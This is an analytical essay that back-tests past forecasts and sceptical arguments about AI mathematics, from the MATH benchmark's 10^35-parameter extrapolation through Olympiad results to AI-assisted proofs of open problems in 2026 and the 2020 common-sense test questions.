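In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and kept 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, including algebra, geometry and probability. One asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from three identical yellow ones, a red, a green and a blue. Two yellow marbles make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. For most of the problems, students have to find an approach rather than just apply a standard school method. A program checks only the final answer, so a model gets credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning was wrong.

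The researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

The language models did far worse. The best was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 6.9% after training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without that training, scored 5.2%. Even when the researchers gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters the whole worked solution except for the final answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

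### Calculating the 10^35

The estimate rests on how accuracy rose with size across four versions of GPT-2.

| Parameters | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a log-linear trend, which means that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. Anyone can reproduce their figure from the first and last rows. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a 15-fold increase, or log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18 tenfold increases, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 points. That gives

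1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.27 points per tenfold increase.

Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, and therefore

33.1 / 1.27 ≈ 26 further tenfold increases.

Increasing 1.5 × 10^9 parameters tenfold 26 times gives about 10^35, which is more than 10^23 times the size of GPT-3. Under this forecast, a large enough model would succeed, so the forecast is not an in-principle argument. It only puts the necessary size far beyond anything people could build.

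The data cover little more than one power of ten in model size, and the estimate extends 26 powers of ten beyond them, so small differences in the scores change it greatly. The gap of 1.5 points between the smallest and largest GPT-2 amounts to 75 of the 5,000 test problems. If the largest model had solved 45 more problems, the same calculation would have given about 10^25 parameters. A model of that size would also have been infeasible, so the practical conclusion was less sensitive to the scores than the estimate was.

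### What Minerva changed

In June 2022 Google researchers announced Minerva, which they had built from PaLM, the company's general-purpose language model. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and scored 50.3% on MATH. Like GPT-2, Minerva was still a transformer that predicted the next piece of text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the improvement to the model's training data and to how the researchers used the model.

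They trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages and research papers containing mathematics, and cleaned the web pages while keeping the formulas intact. In the test, they showed the model four problems with worked solutions so that it would write out its own working before answering. They did not train it on MATH's own practice problems or give it a calculator.

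They also had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. Voting helps because different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
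| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With a single attempt, the smallest Minerva model scored higher than a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. For the largest model, training on mathematical text added about 25 points and voting added another 17. The table doesn't isolate the effect of written-out working, because the evaluation called for worked answers, so PaLM's scores probably include that effect too.

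Scores kept rising after that. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

### The same ideas on small models

Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried asking the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to write a full solution before its answer, and its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that mistakes early in a solution were causing more mistakes later in it.

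They had also tried training a 0.3-billion-parameter model on about three gigabytes of extra text from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Its score went from 6.2% to 6.0%, a difference of only ten problems, so it is fair to say the text had no detectable effect. Someone who read these results in 2021 could reasonably have ruled out two of the three methods that Minerva used a year later.

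But the results came from very small models, which turned out to be a poor guide to larger ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar comparison later the same year, using a 6-billion-parameter model on easier problems. The model scored 5.2% when it had to answer immediately and 20.6% when it wrote out its working. It could also use a calculator for the steps, so the two experiments differ in more than model size. Even so, writing out the working, which had lowered scores in the earlier experiment, roughly quadrupled the score in this one. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that worked solutions could in principle help once models were no longer confused by their own text.

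The paper that gave the 10^35 estimate also reported an experiment that should have made readers more cautious about it. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on a collection of more than five million mostly computer-generated practice exercises, scored 5.4%. A GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters that had not trained on the collection scored 5.2%. The paper itself equated the change of training text with a 130-fold increase in size. The 10^35 estimate applied to only one method, and this result was evidence that a different method would need far fewer parameters.

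### Whether the argument was wrong

This argument dates from 2021, so there is no need to imagine it being made earlier or to ask whether its premises held then. The difficulty is deciding what the claim was.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" forecast, with the qualification "if trends continue", that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future. It added that large gains with practical resources would need new algorithms. As a claim about scaling alone, this has held up fairly well. The paper's trend implies a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. The close match is partly luck, because PaLM differed from GPT-2 in other ways and its scores rose faster with size. The same calculation applied to PaLM's two largest versions gives about 2 × 10^18 parameters for a score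 of 40%, which is 17 powers of ten lower than the original estimate but still impractically large.

Whether Hendrycks and colleagues were right about new algorithms depends on what counts as one. Minerva used voting and prompting with worked examples, which were recent ideas at the time and could generously be called algorithmic advances. However, neither required a new kind of network, and the biggest gain came from more text. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues went further and called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", which is too strong a term for making 64 attempts at a problem and taking a vote.

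A reader could also have simply concluded from the figure of 10^35 parameters that AI would not get 40% on MATH for a very long time. The paper set no date, but this was a natural inference, and some people thought along these lines. One person told the research group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. That version of the argument fails its back-test, because AI reached 40% within about a year and a half.

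The forecast failed as a limit on AI because a trend measured for one method does not bound other methods. The GPT-2 scores came from a single method at four model sizes. Minerva used a different method, which started higher and improved faster. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised its single-attempt score by 13.5 points, where the GPT-2 trend would have predicted about 1. A sceptic can get from "this method would need 10^35 parameters" to "AI will not do this" only by also assuming that nobody will find a much better method in the meantime.

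That premise can be reasonable when many groups have worked on a problem for decades and tried everything they could think of, because slow progress is then some evidence that no easy improvement remains. But in 2021 almost nobody had worked on MATH. A commenter on a later review of the forecasts noted that researchers had tried very few models and methods when people made their predictions, which was a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes. As a precedent, the commenter cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The commenter acknowledged thinking of this only in hindsight.

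### A similar estimate for easier problems

Cobbe and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, made the same kind of calculation for their own benchmark, GSM8K. It contains about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, a farmer milks her cows twice a day and sells some of the milk, and the pupil has to work out how much she earned. The researchers trained GPT-3 models of different sizes on these problems, assumed a log-linear trend, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of them.

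They called this extrapolation naive and used it as a reason to look for a better method. They proposed training a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The first model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose the one it rated highest. This improved the results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Later methods reduced the requirement much further. In 2022 the largest Minerva reached 78.5% on GSM8K by voting. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, working with a verifier, reached 81.5%. That model had nearly eight million times fewer parameters than the extrapolation required. It learned from practice problems and solutions written by a stronger model, GPT-3.5. The trend could not have taken this option into account either, since in 2021 no model was good enough to write such training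 material.

The two estimates had the same logical weakness but led to different advice. Cobbe and colleagues treated 10^16 as the number of parameters that existing methods would need, and suggested a different approach. Readers can't use such a figure to measure how far away a capability is.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters competing for prize money did not predict Minerva either. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize fund of $5,000 for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score on MATH at the end of June in each of the next four years. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7%, and according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. For 2025 they predicted a little over 50%. This surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the benchmark to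 remain difficult for longer.

The actual score for June 2022 was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva, a level the forecasters had expected in 2025. Google published the result on the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that this timing greatly affected the outcome. If Google had waited until July, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic.

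Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have contributed to their error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Even for 2026, the year Samotsvety had been asked about, 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its range. In the Hypermind contest, forecasters also underestimated progress on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but they overestimated progress at recognising images that someone had altered to fool the model.

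Forecasts improved once people knew about the new methods. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the score for June 2023, and his review a year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), found that the true score, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his range. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, initially gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% by 2024, but raised their estimates later in the exercise. Steinhardt attributes the low first estimate to their failure to predict Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for first estimates. He considers this failure a sign of poor intuitions, though he allows that the forecasters may have run out of time.

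Those superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that AI eventually achieved on MATH, and experts gave it 21.4%. The results also give some support to extrapolation. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

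This fits with the failure of the 10^35 estimate, because the two kinds of trend measure different things. A plot of the world's best score each year includes the effect of every new method. The GPT-2 trend held the method fixed and varied only the model's size. Forecasters in 2021 had no yearly trend for MATH because the benchmark was new. By 2025 they had more experience to draw on, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a much more accurate forecast for FrontierMath, a far harder benchmark. The median forecast for the year was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%.

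### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a harder test than MATH. Every year, teams of school students from around the world attempt six new problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They have to write proofs, so guessing the final answer is not enough. A system that takes the test as soon as the problems appear can't have been trained on them.

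Several people put a number on AI's chances of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025.

| Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Paul Christiano | 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | at least 16% |

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in late 2021 about how suddenly AI would progress, and looked for a prediction that would separate their views. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He thought the hardest Olympiad problems, particularly those that need an idea specific to the problem, would be very hard for machines, and gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one. He thought a gold medal was more likely because some problems are almost mechanical and an AI would get four annual attempts, at least one of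 which might have problems that suited it. He also said there was practically no trend to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's credibility over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. One commenter thought that even a factor of 2 was too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. He also committed in advance to a larger revision of his own views, saying that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

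In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs within the time allowed for students, and scored 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions. OpenAI did not enter officially but tested a model on the same problems under the same time limits. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that this model also scored 35. Of the 630 students who competed, 67 won gold.

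Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed it. In 2022, a commenter who had set problems for a similar competition sketched a likely route to the result, in which a specialised program would solve the geometry and other programs would collect points on types of problem that suit machines. The silver medal of 2024 came from specialised systems of roughly this kind, but the gold medals, surprisingly, came from language models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

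The method again mattered as well as the model. Google's system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before giving an answer. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang brought models that were already available, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, up to gold standard on the same problems by having them check and revise their own solutions.

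Some mathematicians objected to the comparison with students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* says that a system that generates many solutions and submits the best one is like a group of students who work separately and hand in their strongest answer. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this. The objection is fair if the question is whether the model is as good as a gifted teenager. But it does not make the forecasts correct, because they were about whether an AI system would reach the gold standard by any method. The article also notes that Olympiad questions are unlike those that professional mathematicians work on. AI has since proved open conjectures as well.

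A single event can't show that a probability of 2.3% was wrong, because unlikely things happen. The tournament provides slightly more evidence. Across MATH, the Olympiad and two other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Four errors in the same direction suggest a real bias, but they aren't independent, because all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

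Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem were better founded. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes the sixth problem of 2025 as very hard and requiring creativity and abstraction. The AI systems did not even find the right final answer. At the 2026 Olympiad, however, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on all six problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

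## Research mathematics and the argument that models cannot find anything new

Unlike an Olympiad problem, an open problem has no known solution, so a machine that solves one has, in at least one sense, found something new. Sceptics have long argued that machines can't do this, and their argument has three main versions. AI settled hundreds of open problems in 2026, which makes 2021 a natural starting point for testing those versions.

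### Lovelace, Penrose and the parrots

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The Engine was a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Guerzhoy treats Lovelace's statement as a claim about computers in general, since the Engine could in principle compute anything that a modern machine can. The following argument applies her claim to mathematics.

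1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. People can order only what they already know how to do.
3. Nobody knows how to solve an open problem.
4. Therefore no machine will solve one.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, starts his argument from Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system powerful enough for arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So a system that proves only truths has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. Penrose's argument has three premises.

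1. A computer program that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system proves only truths, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. Therefore mathematical insight is not computation, at least not of the kind computers do.

This conclusion is about people, so a sceptic who uses it to forecast what machines will do must also assume that solving hard open problems requires a kind of insight that computers lack.

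The third version concerns language models. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called them "stochastic parrots" and described them as haphazardly stitching together pieces of language. Others have extended the idea to research mathematics, which was not the subject of the paper.

1. A language model learns which pieces of text tend to follow which.
2. It can therefore only recombine text from its training data.
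3. Recombining existing text will not solve an open problem.
4. Therefore no language model will solve one.

These premises were at least as plausible in 2021 as they are now. Lovelace's argument implied that no computer would settle an open problem by 2026, and the recombination argument implied that no language model would. Penrose's argument implied the same as Lovelace's if the extra premise was added, but otherwise implied nothing about those five years.

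### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The mathematician Daniel Litt said it was the first result AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

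In July Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that the map can't send two distant points to the same place either. Fable's map, in three dimensions, has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm this. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

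OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On 6 October it released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists look for approximate solutions. The conjecture implies that for a wide range of these problems, improving even slightly on one of the main existing methods is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

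The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found much of the text unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics, but she also said that it introduced a completely new construction.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from the sum of those probabilities by much more than √n. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*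 (2026) certified it the next day, after several independently written programs had checked it.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had seen this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

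### What was new in the unit distance proof

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit.

Two grid points that are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically are √(a² + b²) apart. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, nearly every point in a large grid has 16 neighbours at unit distance. Each pair involves two points, so a grid of n points has about 8n such pairs.

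The two ways of writing 65 come from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

which correspond to 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Multiplying 65 by another suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours. But it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger, and the suitable primes themselves keep getting larger. For the best choice, the number of pairs is about

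n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n grows too, though very slowly, and the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall towards 1 for every arrangement of points.

The model's proof, as OpenAI (2026) describes it, replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called algebraic number fields, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. To show that suitable fields exist, it uses class field towers, which are chains of number fields that each build on the one before, and a theory of Golod and Shafarevich, which shows that some of these chains never end. The proof establishes that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The exponent therefore doesn't always fall towards 1, and the conjecture is false.

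The original proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. This is a small improvement for any number of points a person could draw, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10^71. It matters because it increases the rate of growth, where mathematicians had made essentially no progress on Erdős's construction for 80 years.

Number theorists already knew all these tools, and geometers already knew that Erdős's grid was related to Gaussian integers. The proof showed for the first time that much deeper number theory could improve on the grid. Noga Alon, a leading expert, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and he found the answer surprising. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote a companion paper, asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated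 yes".

### Recombination, search and checking

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". A sceptic could take this as support for the recombination argument, since the model had applied known tools to a known problem.

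The argument fails its back-test on either meaning of "recombining". If recombining means repeating stretches of text from the training data, the second premise is false, because nobody had written a proof that connected these subjects in this way. If it includes finding a new use for known ideas, the second premise may well be true, but then the third is false, because in 2026 this kind of recombination solved an open problem that experts had been unable to solve.

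Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model could have found the counterexample just by trying huge numbers of possibilities and checking which ones worked, as a more careful sceptic might suggest. Fable's map consists of three polynomials in three variables, with degrees up to seven. For the map's Jacobian determinant to be constant, 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, which is far too few to make this likely by luck.

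Tao explains the counterexample by multiplying polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The pairs are far enough apart that a small change to any one of them still changes the product. This gives a map that sends three distant points to one place but never sends neighbouring points to the same place. It remains to show that a suitable set of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. People worked out this account after they had the counterexample, so it doesn't show how Fable arrived at the map.

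OpenAI reports that the model behind the unit distance proof was a general-purpose one that nobody had set up to search through proof strategies. The October results were also fairly cheap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing on average. They found that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, where a search might find the right object by chance.

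Checking clearly matters, however. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by 20 November, several AI proofs without Lean certificates had needed retraction, and none with certificates had. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, points out that Alpöge relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more with mathematics than with other fields, and mathematics in 2026 fits that prediction well. His argument is a reason to doubt that AI will do as well in medicine or business, where nobody can check an answer so thoroughly, but it doesn't suggest that the mathematics wasn't new.

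Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and was useful for little else. The comparison fits the unit distance proof poorly because of the kind of model that produced it.

### Who chose the problems

People chose every problem in the 2026 record. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's questions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample.

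This doesn't save Lovelace's argument, because asking for a proof is different from knowing how to find it, and her second premise treats the two as the same. The engineers who train a model know how to reward it for correct answers, but they don't know the proofs it will later write. The premise had failed long before 2021, so the argument already ruled out things that machines had done. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though its programmers could not have, and in 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. A defender may reply that the credit for whatever a machine finds belongs to the people who built it, but then the argument no longer rules out any discovery.

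Mathematicians often work on other people's questions too. Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody would have called Moshkovitz unoriginal if she had proved it. AI may be worse at finding good questions than at answering them, but the results of 2026 don't test this.

A better objection is that if a company tries thousands of problems and announces the ones that worked, the successes may just be the problems that happened to suit a machine. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model settled 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted in October, or about 9%, and some of those only in part. After an earlier release of ten results, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. This kind of selection makes the models look more capable on average than they are. But the argument was that models would solve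 no open problems, and their failures on the other 91% don't change the fact that they solved some.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had named it long in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes this point and adds that no other mathematical problem had been so widely proposed as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

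It is weaker evidence in another way, because Alpöge guided the work for months. By his own account, he planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. In one of his examples, an older proof of a related theorem depends on counting certain points more than once, and there is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain whose length grows as the square root of the number of terms in the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

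Marcus concludes that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. That may be right, and the two contributions would be hard to separate, so the unit distance proof and the October release are better tests of whether a model can find something new. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the October results came from a single prompt, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

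### Penrose and understanding

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on the premise that a sceptic must add to Penrose's argument. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof independently and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It is therefore a proof inside a fixed formal system, and Gödel's theorem concerns only statements that such a system can't prove. A program that listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though this would take longer than the universe will last. The obstacle for computers was always time, and Gödel's theorem implies nothing about how quickly a program can find a proof that exists.

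The same is true of any open problem that has a proof from standard axioms. So the added premise was doubtful in 2021, and by 2026 it was false for some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

A defender of Penrose's own argument can accept that Claude produced correct proofs but deny that it understood them, and no list of theorems will settle whether it did. The usual objection to the argument, which doesn't depend on recent AI, is that people can see that G is true only if they know that the system proves no falsehoods. If a person's mathematical ability were equivalent to some enormously complicated system, that person would probably have no way of knowing that the system proves no falsehoods.

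The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also appeal to understanding, but they mean the understanding people get from a proof. They define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from, and by that standard 17 million lines of code don't qualify. Alpöge wrote that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. By 22 November Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide to the proof, with help from several AI systems, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to explain the ideas properly.

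This describes the Riemann proof better than the others. Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample one day after Alpöge announced it, and a group of mathematicians had a readable account of the unit distance proof ready when OpenAI released the result. In both cases people could say what was new. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but this was weak evidence because so few people had understood any of it by then.

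### Forecasts with dates

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who deny that AI will do something and then, once AI has done it, insist that nobody ever denied it. Dated forecasts are useful here because nobody can revise them afterwards.

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of its problems, and Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. By the end of 2025, about 13 months later, the best score was 40.7%, so he was wrong about a large part of the benchmark, though most of the problems were still unsolved. His forecast was about how hard the problems were, not whether models could find anything new, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

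Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were much further out. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof appeared, and that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Metaculus rarely update their forecasts, so the date they believed at the time was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

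Häggström also recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who took this criticism seriously would have expected to wait much longer than 26 months, although Marcus did not quite predict that AI would never solve it.

None of these forecasts depended on the premise that machines can't originate anything. Someone could reject all three arguments and still expect the Riemann hypothesis to take decades, because mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 150 years. The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved a weaker version that autumn.

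## Common sense, meaning and the test questions of 2020

In 2020, critics of language models published arguments together with questions that models then got wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, used questions about trophies and lost keys to argue that training on text does not produce understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that such training never could. These arguments are easy to back-test because anyone can put the same questions to a later model. But the critics also made claims about what happens inside a model, which correct answers may not settle.

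### Trophies, keys and grape juice

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of unfinished sentences that GPT-2 had completed badly. He regarded GPT-2 as a huge experiment in whether a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience, an idea he traced to the philosopher John Locke. He wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" because the model's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" even with massive amounts of text. He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

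Scott Alexander repeated the test in *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2022), giving a later version of GPT-3 nine of the sentences that GPT-2 had failed. Six of the nine were about counting, locations and languages.

| Situation in the sentence | GPT-2 | Later GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies | 4 |
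| Keys left in a pub before going home | On an "old genie" in a tower in England | In my purse |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent … | Creole | Greek |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent … | Spanish | Spanish |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent … | English | German |

Alexander gave the later model between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strict the marker is. He also tried a similar sentence of his own each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

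Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the wording. Most people from Trenton, New Jersey, speak English, but hardly anyone tells another English speaker, in English, that they are fluent in it, so a person from Trenton who mentions being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up there, GPT-3 answered English. It also gave the right location for the keys when he asked directly.

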